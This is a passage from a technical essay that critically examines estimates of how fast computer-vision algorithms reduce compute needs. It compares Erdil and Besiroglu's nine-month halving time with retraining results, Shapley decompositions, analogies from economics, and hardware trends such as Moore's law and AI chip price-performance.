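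The second reason is that better code libraries get more speed from the same chips. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the AlexNet reimplementation benefited from libraries that the original lacked. This would hide part of the progress if compute were measured in time or money. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, which a faster library doesn't change, and they say their figure omits gains from better use of the chips.

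Faster libraries could affect the nine-month estimate only through the hardware method, and their effect is limited. To account for the difference between nine and 16 months, chip utilisation would have to rise by half every year, or about 57-fold over a decade. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it would have had to start below 2%. This calculation assumes that Erdil and Besiroglu used the hardware method for every model.

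The reimplementation probably had better starting parameters, which would affect a count of operations. But this would turn 16 months into nine only if the original AlexNet needed about 15 times as much compute as the reimplementation to reach the same accuracy. That is hard to believe, because the original reached a higher final accuracy. Architecture search doesn't explain the gap either. Without EfficientNet, ShuffleNet v2 held the record in June 2018, and the halving time up to that point is also 16 months.

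The scale at which each study compares methods is a better candidate. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that researchers increasingly design algorithms for large training runs. They compare this with ordinary computer science, where a procedure that takes 1,000 × N steps for a problem of size N is slower than one that takes N² steps when N is below 1,000, but far faster when N is a million. Hernandez and Brown counted each network's compute only up to the point where it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and the advantages of algorithms designed for large runs may barely show that early. The published models, by contrast, ran at the scale their developers intended. If this is the explanation, both figures are sound but measure different things, and the nine months is an average over models of very different sizes. The formula can't test this, because it assumes that progress multiplies compute by the same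 factor at every scale.

The estimate also depends on the formula. Thompson and colleagues fitted a simpler one, with no term for data, to 80 ImageNet models. In their fit, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 14%, close to the 15% that Erdil and Besiroglu's coefficients imply for AlexNet. But each additional year lowers it by only 5%, compared with about 7% in Erdil and Besiroglu's fit. Three years of better algorithms are therefore worth a tenfold increase in compute, so compute requirements halve every 11 months. This brings the estimate from published vision models a little closer to the 16 months from retraining. The two collections of models overlap, so the result is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

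## Working out whether the savings are in compute or in data

The nine-month halving time comes only from the compute half of the formula. To conclude that better algorithms saved mostly compute, Erdil and Besiroglu also had to work out how much data those algorithms saved. They estimated that effective compute grew about 2.7 times as fast as effective data, and that compute-saving progress added between 4 and 11 times as much accuracy as data-saving progress.

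### How fast effective compute and effective data grew

Effective compute grows at a yearly log rate of α_year / α_compute, and effective data at β_year / β_data.

| | Log rate per year | 95% interval | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1.01 | 0.25 to 2.15 | 2.7× | 8 months |
| Effective data | 0.38 | −0.47 to 1.34 | 1.5× | 22 months |

These published rates differ from those given by the rounded coefficients, which are 1.03 and 0.30 (a ratio of 3.4 to 1), probably because the published rates are averages over the bootstrap refits.

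The interval for data extends well below zero. A negative rate would mean that newer methods needed more images than older ones to do equally well, and the vision transformer shows how that can happen. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained one on JFT-300M, which holds about 300 million images. It reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet after 680 core-days of training (a core-day is one core of Google's TPUv3 chip running for a day). BiT-L, a very large convolutional network trained on the same collection, had reached 87.54% after 9,900 core-days. The transformer was slightly more accurate with nearly 15 times less compute, although Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the training schedule and other settings also affect the comparison.

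When trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images without strong regularization, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. They therefore raised the multiplier on compute (G) but, at least at first, lowered the multiplier on data (H). *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* later introduced the DeiT procedure, which recovered much of the loss in data efficiency. β_year measures only the net effect of such changes. An estimate near zero could mean that researchers made little progress in data efficiency, or that they made substantial progress but offset it by adopting architectures that need more examples.

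Erdil and Besiroglu also report that effective compute grew about 20 times as much as effective data between the smallest and largest models in their collection. This figure is weak evidence about algorithms, because it includes the growth in actual compute and images. It also compares e^C with e^D, which track how far the two error terms shrank, not amounts of compute or numbers of images.

### Dividing a gain in accuracy among its causes

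A growth rate doesn't measure how much a saving mattered, since a developer who already has plenty of images gains little from using them more efficiently. So Erdil and Besiroglu also compared pairs of well-known networks and estimated how much each cause contributed to the gain in accuracy.

Each cause's contribution is hard to determine because it depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, the fitted coefficients give AlexNet an accuracy of 60.7%, and they give a hypothetical 2016 network with the same images and 20 times the compute an accuracy of 76.1%, a gain of 15.4 points. Four years of improvement in the use of compute adds 9.6 points if it comes before the increase in compute, but only 7.3 points if it comes after, because the extra compute has already removed some of the error.

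The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order. Three things change in the example, so there are six orders. The table gives each contribution in percentage points.

| Order of the changes | Better use of compute | Better use of data | 20 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of compute, use of data, more compute | 9.6 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
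| Use of compute, more compute, use of data | 9.6 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Use of data, use of compute, more compute | 9.7 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Use of data, more compute, use of compute | 7.4 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| More compute, use of compute, use of data | 7.3 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| More compute, use of data, use of compute | 7.4 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| **Average** | **8.5** | **0.7** | **6.2** |
| **Share of the gain** | **55%** | **5%** | **40%** |

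The averages always add up to the whole gain, and two causes that make the same difference in every order get the same share. In this example, compute-augmenting progress contributes almost 12 times as much as data-augmenting progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to 11 pairs drawn from six real networks. ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 are convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet images. BiT-L and ViT-e, a larger vision transformer, were trained on much larger datasets. Here are six of the pairs, with the ratio calculated from the published shares.

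| Pair | Compute-augmenting progress | Data-augmenting progress | More compute | More images | Ratio of the two kinds of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 59.7% | 5.2% | 35.1% | none added | 11.5 |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 64.7% | 5.9% | 29.3% | none added | 11.0 |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 35.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 12.1% | 7.3 |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36.0% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 6.4 |
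| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 27.7% | 6.4% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 4.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 24.2% | 6.1% | 41.6% | 28.1% | 4.0 |

The paper lists a fall in error of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet50 and 24.0 points from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but both figures are probably mistakes. In the same table, the error falls by 27.6 points from AlexNet to ViT-e and by 13.8 from ResNet50 to ViT-e, which leaves 13.8 from AlexNet to ResNet50. The same subtraction gives 17.6 from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. The percentage shares seem unaffected, since four years of data-augmenting progress are worth about 0.7 points in the formula, which is 5% of 13.8 but only 3% of 23.7.

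In their summary for Epoch's website, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 45% of the overall gain to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data, with over three quarters of the algorithmic part compute-augmenting. This split fits the pairs that run from AlexNet to the large recent networks fairly well, but it doesn't fit every pair. Algorithms account for 71% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. A plain average over the 11 pairs gives 43% compute, 41% algorithms and 17% data, but it isn't definitive either, because the pairs share networks and cover overlapping years.

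An appendix repeats the analysis with gains measured in log-odds, a scale on which going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 60% to 61%. The shares hardly change. For AlexNet to ViT-e, for example, the share for compute-augmenting progress falls from 36.0% to 33.7%, and the share for data-augmenting progress rises from 5.6% to 6.5%. So the result doesn't depend much on how accuracy gains are measured, but it still depends on the coefficients, which are the same in both versions and for every pair of models.

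### Why the ratios differ

Growth rates compare amounts of input, and the Shapley shares compare points of accuracy. Two steps lead from one to the other.

The fitted formula has different exponents for compute and images. Tenfold more effective compute adds 0.154 × ln 10, or 0.35, to C, while tenfold more effective data adds only 0.063 × ln 10, or 0.15, to D. Data-augmenting progress is slower, and each doubling also has less effect. Together, these two differences make the ratio of the yearly coefficients α_year / β_year = 0.159 / 0.019, or about 8.4 to 1.

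The other step depends on how much error each term still causes. For a small change, the formula gives

proportional gain in accuracy = (1 − logistic(C)) × change in C + (1 − logistic(D)) × change in D

1 − logistic(C) is the share of accuracy lost to limited compute, and 1 − logistic(D) is the share lost to limited data. A network that loses little accuracy to limited compute can't gain much from using compute more efficiently. The table applies this to AlexNet, the invented network from 2016, and another invented network from 2019 with 300 million images and 1,000 times AlexNet's compute.

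| Network | Lost to limited compute | Lost to limited data | Yearly gain from compute-augmenting relative to data-augmenting progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 29% | 14% | 17 to 1 |
| 2016, 20 times the compute | 12% | 13% | 7.5 to 1 |
| 2019, 1,000 times the compute | 4.5% | 9.5% | 3.9 to 1 |

The published ratios of 4 to 11 are averages over such changing conditions. They are highest for pairs that begin with AlexNet and end with modestly sized networks, because limited compute causes a large part of the error throughout.

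Erdil and Besiroglu observe that the ratio declines for later networks, and suggest that compute-augmenting inventions became relatively less important as compute budgets grew. The reasoning makes sense, but the decline follows from the formula, which gives both kinds of progress a constant pace. The ratio must therefore fall whenever compute grows much faster than the number of images, so the decline doesn't show that researchers turned their attention from compute to data.

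### Data savings that look like compute savings

When an experiment uses a fixed training set, a saving in data can be measured as a saving in compute. The fitted formula gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be.

With 1.28 million images, the formula's ceiling on accuracy rose from 85.6% in 2012 to 87.8% in 2022. Even a rise this small can save a lot of compute, because getting close to the ceiling takes enormous amounts of it. A developer aiming for 84% had to get within 1.6 points of the ceiling in 2012, but only within 3.8 points in 2022.

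The next table shows how far the compute requirement fell between 2012 and 2022 for three targets, calculated from the coefficients with the same 1.28 million images each time.

| Target accuracy | Reduction from better use of compute | Further reduction from better use of data | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000-fold | 1.7-fold | 52,000-fold |
| 80% | 30,000-fold | 8.5-fold | 260,000-fold |
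| 84% | 30,000-fold | 260-fold | 8 million-fold |

Compute-augmenting progress contributes the same amount in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from data-augmenting progress. This is why the halving times in the paper's appendix get shorter as the target gets harder.

Retraining networks from different years to 84% accuracy and counting operations would give a halving time of a little over five months, which would seem to show very fast compute-augmenting progress. Repeating the experiment on half or twice as many images would test whether that is right, because the saving would change with the size of the training set only if some of it came from data.

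Counting only the ImageNet images can lead to the opposite mistake of overstating the savings in data. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained BiT-L on JFT-300M and then adapted it to ImageNet with small numbers of labelled images. With five per category, or 5,000 in all, it reached 72.0% accuracy, while AlexNet reached about 63% with 1.28 million. From these figures alone, the data requirement would seem to have fallen more than 250-fold, but BiT-L had already learned from 300 million other images. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this error by including the extra images in their decomposition, which shows that they contributed substantially to BiT-L's performance.

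### How well the evidence supports the conclusion

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that α_year is statistically distinguishable from zero and β_year is not. This is good evidence that compute-augmenting progress happened, but weaker evidence that it was faster than data-augmenting progress, because a poorly measured effect can still be large. The interval for effective data extends to a log rate of 1.34 a year, above the central estimate for compute, and overlaps the compute interval from 0.25 to 1.34.

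Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are equal. If the two estimates were independent and normally distributed, their intervals would imply standard errors of about 0.49 and 0.46, and the difference of 0.63 between the rates would have a standard error of 0.67. The odds that effective compute really grew faster would then be about five to one. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the same models determine both estimates and the bootstrap distributions are skewed.

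The comparison in terms of accuracy is somewhat more robust. In the worked example, data-augmenting progress contributes 0.7 points and compute-augmenting progress 8.5. If β_year alone rises to the top of its interval, 0.089, compute-augmenting progress still contributes 2.8 times as much as data-augmenting progress. If α_year alone falls to the bottom of its interval, 0.028, it contributes 2.5 times as much. Data-augmenting progress contributes more, by 1.7 to 1, only if both changes are made at once.

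Both changes might well occur together. Newer networks are more accurate than older ones with similar resources, and a fit that attributes less of this improvement to better use of compute has to attribute more of it to something else, possibly better use of data. The paper gives no interval for the Shapley ratios and doesn't report how α_year and β_year vary together, so readers can't tell how many of the refits would reverse the conclusion.

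The underlying weakness is that training set size varies so little. ImageNet's 1.28 million images are the standard training set, and probably most of the models in the collection used them, though the paper gives no count. If every model had, the term β_data × log(data) would be zero for all of them, and any value of β_data would fit equally well. The growth rate of effective data, which has β_data in the denominator, could then be anything.

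With a single training set, only the shape of the accuracy curve could separate β_year from α_year. Better use of compute moves networks closer to the accuracy ceiling, while better use of data raises it. These effects look alike in networks far below the ceiling, including most of the early ones. Telling them apart requires networks with enough compute that the ceiling is what limits their accuracy, and confidence that the formula describes the ceiling correctly.

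The only information about the effect of more images comes from networks trained on larger collections, such as BiT-L, which also used much more compute. The BiT series illustrates the problem well because Kolesnikov and colleagues trained the same architecture on three collections. The network and image size were the same, so relative compute can be calculated from the number of images and the number of passes over them. The two right-hand columns show the accuracy predicted for the other versions from the measured accuracy of the smallest, BiT-S.

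| | Images | Passes | Compute relative to BiT-S | Measured accuracy | Predicted with the fitted coefficients | Predicted if images have no effect of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 1.28 million | 90 | 1× | 81.3% | | |
| BiT-M | 14.2 million | 90 | 11× | 85.4% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| BiT-L | 300 million | 40 | 104× | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |

The fitted coefficients predict the larger versions well, and about half of the predicted gain from BiT-S to BiT-L comes from the data term. The last column keeps the same α_compute but replaces the data term with a fixed ceiling of 95%, so that more images help only by giving the network more to compute on. This predicts the results about equally well, though it would still have to fit the other models in the collection. BiT is one of the cleanest examples of a network trained on very different numbers of images, but its results don't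 show whether the data term should account for half the gain or none of it.

The vision evidence makes it likely that compute-augmenting progress improved accuracy more than data-augmenting progress did between 2012 and the early 2020s, but it doesn't establish how much more. A ratio such as 11 to 1 depends mostly on the estimate of β_year, and the true value could easily be several times larger than that estimate or below zero.

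### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this difficulty decades earlier, when they tried to determine whether technical change favoured capital or labour. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one input with the other when relative prices change.

Suppose wages rise faster than the cost of machinery over 30 years, and workers' share of income falls. One explanation is that businesses can easily replace workers with machines and did so as wages rose. Another is that they can't easily replace workers, but new technology reduced the need for labour. The same history fits both explanations. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that this problem is general. A time series of output, inputs and marginal products can't by itself identify the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily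 one input can replace another (Oberfield and Raval 2014, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*). Economists also need price changes that are unrelated to the direction of technical change.

In vision, the answer depends on how far compute can replace images. If a recent network is more accurate than its training set would suggest, the reason may be that compute substitutes well for images and the developer used a lot of it, or that newer methods extract more from each image. Compute and the largest training sets both grew over time, so the published results fit either explanation to some extent.

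Economists usually deal with this problem by adding assumptions. According to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018), much of the literature on the elasticity assumes that technical change favours neither input. Oberfield and Raval add that studies of whole economies commonly assume either no bias or a constant one, and that the elasticity estimates from these studies range from 0.5 to 1.5. Cheaper capital raises labour's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1, so this range doesn't settle the direction of the effect. Like the assumption of constant bias, Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption of constant yearly coefficients makes an estimate possible, but the estimate's reliability depends on that assumption.

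Some economists think the pessimism about time series is overdone. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) used simulated data to show that identification can work under certain conditions, and that it helps to estimate the production function together with the equations that describe how businesses choose their inputs. But when Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable*, fitted such a system to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, the likelihood had several peaks and the estimates did not clearly separate substitution from technical change. Very different sets of coefficients for the vision formula also fitted the data about equally well.

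Oberfield and Raval instead compared individual manufacturing plants within a single year. Technology as a whole can't differ between plants in the same year, so differences in local conditions can show how readily plants substitute capital for labor. They found an elasticity of about 0.5 within plants in 1987. Production also shifts between plants when prices change, which raises the elasticity to 0.71 for American manufacturing as a whole.

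Image classifiers resemble the plants more than a national economy because research groups publish many networks each year. So the 1978 theorem doesn't rule out separating compute-saving from data-saving progress in vision. But comparing networks from the same year helps only if they differ in both compute and number of training images, and researchers chose the same training set to make their results comparable.

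### What data would separate the two

The most informative experiment would train networks with methods from several different years, varying the number of training images and the amount of compute for each year's methods. The results for each year would show how much images and compute each contribute to performance. Comparing the years would then show whether the newer methods made better use of images or of compute.

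Parts of this experiment have been done. Rosenfeld and colleagues varied network size and the number of ImageNet images independently, but used only one training procedure. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on each of their three collections, and found that enlarging only the network or only the collection could reduce performance. Their study isolates the effect of collection size less well than Rosenfeld's because the collections differ in more than size. JFT-300M has 18,291 categories, and an automatic system labelled its images, so about 20% of the labels are noisy. Neither study makes the comparison across years.

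A less expensive design directly estimates the ceiling, which is the best performance possible with a fixed amount of data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* for language models, where some other evidence points to the opposite split from the one in vision. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) but did not limit compute. With standard methods, larger models eventually did worse: one with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher error than one with 600 million. With much stronger regularization, up to 30 times the usual setting, the error fell steadily with model size, so the researchers could fit a curve and estimate the level it would approach with unlimited compute.

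They also averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, which lowered that level further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination, even with infinite compute. This factor directly measures H for one set of methods relative to another, because compute no longer limits either of them. The estimate relies on extrapolation, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. But the estimated level for the regularized method varied by at most 0.02 between repeated runs, much less than the 0.16 gap between that method and a well-tuned collection of averaged models.

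A vision version would use the methods of 2012 and 2022 to train larger and larger networks on the same ImageNet subset, and estimate where accuracy levels off for each. Repeating this for several subsets would show how many more images the older methods need to reach the same level. The hardest decision would be how much to tune the older methods. Kim and colleagues found that regularization has to suit the size of the model, so if the 2012 settings were left untouched, poor tuning might be mistaken for a shortage of data. Replacing them with today's regularization, however, would give the older methods part of the progress that the experiment is supposed to measure.

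## Comparing the halving time with Moore's law and AI chips

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that compute-saving innovations in vision arrived more than twice as fast as Moore's law. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but people also use the name for gains in chips' speed, price and energy use. These have improved at different rates, and a developer estimating the cost of a training run needs the price trend more than the transistor trend.

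### Transistors, speed, price and energy

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) quotes his prediction of 65,000 components per chip by 1975. That year he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and this version held up well. According to TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor every two years gives 54 billion in 2020, the same number as in Nvidia's A100.

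Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have more than 200 billion transistors, according to MUFG's *Huangs Law Replaces Moores Law Using Software on a Chip* (2026). That is nearly two doublings from the A100 in about four years, so the transistor count is still close to the trend. But Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and each has less than twice as many transistors as the A100. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) measures density, which excludes the effect of such packaging, and puts the doubling time at more than three years.

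Chip speed has grown faster than transistor count. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 Nvidia datacenter chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak operations per second at 16-bit precision rose 62% a year, doubling every 17 months. Part of that growth came from the switch to 16-bit hardware. Chips before 2016 had none, so the researchers used their 32-bit speed instead. Nvidia then added 16-bit units and, a year later, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in one step), which together raised the figure roughly tenfold.

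Epoch AI finds that chip performance grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, before counting the additional improvements from tensor cores and special number formats. In its list of chips, the V100 of 2017, Nvidia's first with tensor cores, performs 1.2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, and the Blackwell Ultra of 2025, which also has them, performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵. That is a 21-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 22 months, close to Moore's law.

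Nvidia claims a much faster rate. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* reports that Nvidia's chief scientist proposed "Huang's Law", named after the company's chief executive, which predicts a 1,000-fold gain every ten years. This means a doubling every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the claim mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further.

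Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025, it rose 49% a year after inflation, doubling about every 21 months (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so performing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. The estimate covers only three years and depends heavily on one change of chip generation, since price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Growth is slower over longer periods. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 41% a year at 16 bits since 2007, and Epoch AI's overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

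Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency doubles every two years. (The later overview pairs the same 40% with a doubling time of 2.7 years, but 40% a year implies 2.1 years.) Del Sozzo and colleagues find that efficiency grows faster for the best Nvidia chip of each year.

| Measure | Chips and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
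|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Intel 4004 to Nvidia A100, 1971–2020 | 41% | 24 months |
| 16-bit operations per second per chip | Nvidia datacenter chips, 2007–2025 | 62% | 17 months |
| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | Nvidia datacenter chips, 2007–2025 | 41% | 24 months |
| Computing power per dollar | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 21 months |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt | Nvidia's best chip each year, 2007–2025 | 55% | 19 months |
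| 16-bit operations per second per watt | Leading AI chips, up to 2024 | 40% | 25 months |

The speed, price and energy figures are all based on manufacturers' published peak speeds. Real training is slower, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.4 years, so newer chips have less bandwidth for each operation they could perform.

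### Are vision algorithms more than twice as fast?

Moore's law's doubling time of 24 months is 2.7 times the estimated halving time of 8.95 months, so the claim that vision algorithms improved more than twice as fast as Moore's law holds at the central estimate. But the claim requires a halving time below 12 months, and the bootstrap interval extends to 25.4 months, slightly slower than Moore's law. The data therefore don't rule out that vision algorithms improved only as fast as Moore's law.

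That possibility is remote if the statistical model is right. The 80% interval in Epoch AI's forecasting tool extends to 15 months at the slow end. If the yearly rates follow a roughly normal distribution, there is about a one-in-five chance that the halving time is longer than 12 months, and about a one-in-fifty chance that it is longer than 24. So, based on the 2022 estimate, it is fairly safe to say that algorithmic progress is faster than Moore's law, but only probable that it is more than twice as fast. These chances don't account for errors in the formula itself. Hernandez and Brown's retraining experiments, which don't use the formula, gave a halving time of 16 months, or 1.5 times the pace of Moore's law.

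The comparison also depends on which hardware trend replaces Moore's law. With a halving time of nine months, vision algorithms again improved about 2.7 times as fast as operations per dollar, which doubled every 24 months. The ratio rises to 3.4 with Epoch AI's longer-run figure of 2.5 years. Vision algorithms improved only 1.9 times as fast as the speed of a single chip, and with a halving time of 16 months they would have had almost no lead over it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that, for language models, algorithmic gains may even trail hardware in small training runs.

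### What the interval means over ten years

Small differences in halving time compound into very large differences in total gain, as the table shows for several rates over ten years. For the algorithmic rates, the last column gives AlexNet's 370 billion training operations per image divided by that gain.

| Halving or doubling time | Gain over ten years | Training operations left per image |
|---|---|---|
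| 4 months (fast end) | 1.1 billion-fold | 340 |
| 9 months (central estimate) | 10,000-fold | 36 million |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 180-fold | 2 billion |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 32-fold | |
| 25 months (slow end) | 28-fold | 13 billion |

The fast end can't be an observed saving, because 340 operations would be too few even to read the roughly 150,000 numbers in one AlexNet input image.

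The formula can still produce such a figure because it expresses better methods as the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect. If extra compute improves accuracy only a little, matching even a modest improvement in methods takes an enormous amount of compute. With α_compute at the bottom of its interval, 0.075, and α_year unchanged, the halving time would be 3.9 months. This would mostly reflect how little old networks gain from more compute. Testing that would require training the networks of 2012 with up to a billion times their original compute, which nobody has done.

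Even the central estimate looks too fast to hold for a whole decade at AlexNet's accuracy. The lightest of Hernandez and Brown's networks need about four times the table's 36 million operations just to classify one image, before any training. A network could still reach the total by learning from a small part of the images, but that would also require a large saving in data. The 10,000-fold figure is more plausible as an estimate of how much more compute the old methods would need to match accurate modern networks. It is also sensitive to rounding, since the fitted coefficients themselves give about 30,000-fold.

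### How algorithms, chips and spending combine

Algorithmic progress and hardware progress multiply because they act on different parts of the bill:

cost of reaching a given accuracy = operations needed × cost per operation

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, and better chips reduce the cost of each one. Spending more doesn't make a given accuracy cheaper, but it buys more operations. The effective compute that a developer can afford is therefore

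effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × G

where G is the algorithmic multiplier on compute, as before. Yearly factors multiply, and doublings per year add. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses doublings per year for this reason and converts Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to 0.75 of them. In the example below, the budget is invented.

| Source of growth | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Factor per year |
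|---|---|---|---|
| Vision algorithms (2022 estimate) | 9 months | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Operations per dollar | 24 months | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Budget | 12 months | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| **Effective compute** | **4.2 months** | **2.83** | **7.1** |

With a constant budget, the first two rows give 1.83 doublings a year, so the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy halves every six and a half months.

Only one of the hardware trends belongs in such a calculation, because they overlap. Extra transistors are part of the reason chips became faster, and operations per dollar are operations per chip divided by the price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that prices rose 15% a year. Dividing the 62% growth in operations per chip by that price growth (1.62 / 1.15) gives almost exactly their 41% for operations per dollar. The right trend is operations per dollar if the developer is short of money, operations per watt if it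 is short of electricity, and operations per chip if it can't get more chips.

Spending has driven most of the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the reported growth in compute, though the performance-per-dollar trend begins only in 2023. Measured in doublings, better performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth in compute.

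Electricity shows a similar pattern. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, while their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. Together, these rates give about 2.7 times the performance each year, with efficiency accounting for only about 30% of the doublings in performance.

This explains how algorithms could improve more than twice as fast as Moore's law yet contribute only about as much to accuracy as compute did. The share Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to compute includes the effect of larger budgets and longer training runs as well as better chips. Their conclusion that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally to progress in vision therefore overstates hardware's contribution.

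### Where the same gain can enter twice

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each gain appears in just one of them. Gains from faster software libraries could easily appear in both. Trends in peak speed exclude these gains, but a trend based on timed training runs would include them. The nine-month estimate may already include some of them, because Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed fixed utilisation, so a forecaster who combined it with a trend from timed runs would count any such gains twice.

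Number formats cause a similar problem. A 16-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just like a 32-bit one, so switching to 16 bits doesn't change a network's operation count. The entire benefit is that the chip runs faster, which the hardware trend already includes. Listing low-precision training as an algorithmic saving too would count that gain twice.

The choice of number format can change a hardware comparison considerably. According to Epoch AI's overview, Nvidia's H100 (2022) performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 (2016). That figure matches a comparison of the H100's 16-bit speed with the P100's 32-bit speed. If 16-bit speeds are used for both chips, the factor is about nine.

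The saving from sparsity is easy to count twice, once as fewer operations and once as a faster chip. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles the chip's advertised peak speed. Suppose a developer sets half of a network's weights to zero in this pattern. If the developer counts only the remaining multiplications, the number of operations halves. If the developer also uses the advertised sparse speed, the time per operation halves too. The calculated saving is then fourfold, but the real saving is at most twofold.

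Lu addresses this problem by defining compute as the number of operations a network would need if it skipped no zeros and used the same format for every number. Anything that does this work with fewer resources then counts as efficiency, which Lu divides into contributions from silicon, number formats, architecture and systems. Otherwise, Lu warns, developers may redefine compute in a way that hides an engineering gain. The definition works well for number formats and sparsity, but less well when researchers replace one network with a quite different one, as they did repeatedly in vision, because the reference network then changes too.

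Some gains depend on algorithms and hardware together. Tensor cores speed up matrix multiplication, so they do little for networks that rarely use it, and networks that rely on it have less of an advantage on chips without tensor cores. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that newer architectures are strong partly because they make heavy use of optimised matrix multiplication. If so, part of the measured algorithmic progress depended on particular chips, and it might have been slower if chip design had taken another direction.

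Multiplying an algorithm's compute saving by the trend in peak chip speed can overstate how much faster training has become, because the new algorithm may use the chip less efficiently. If it needs a tenth as many operations but runs at a third of the chip's usual utilisation, training on that chip is only about 3.3 times faster.

### Progress on other computing problems

Erdil and Besiroglu summarise several studies that compare algorithmic progress with hardware progress in older fields. Katja Grace (2013) studied six areas, including game playing, factoring large numbers and physics simulation, and found that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware did. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) traced algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Algorithms for about half of the problems they studied had improved little or not at all. The rest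 typically improved as fast as Moore's law or faster, at least for moderate problem sizes.

Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) ran old and new solvers on old and new computers. They tested linear programs, which seek the best plan under linear constraints, and a harder kind in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Between 2001 and 2020, computers became about 20 times faster at this work. Better algorithms made solvers nine times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on the harder kind. Even the 50-fold gain means that speed doubled only once every three and a half years or so, compared with every 13 months in Bixby's measurements of commercial solvers. The hardware gain is also surprisingly small, since Moore's law implies about 700 times as many transistors over 19 years. Evidently the solvers could use only a fraction of the extra transistors.

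For SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, Johannes Fichte and colleagues (2020) found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware over two decades. In computer chess, Tom Adamczewski (2022) found that hardware was about twice as important as software.

A halving time of nine months is fast compared with these results. In most of the fields, algorithms and hardware contributed gains of the same order of magnitude, whereas a nine-month halving time would mean that vision algorithms improved much faster than the price-performance of chips. Vision may be unusual, because it attracted a lot of research after 2012 and its methods were far from mature. But the older fields are a reason to take the longer halving times in the interval for vision seriously, especially since the retraining experiments also suggest slower progress.

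## Testing the split on language models and on training data

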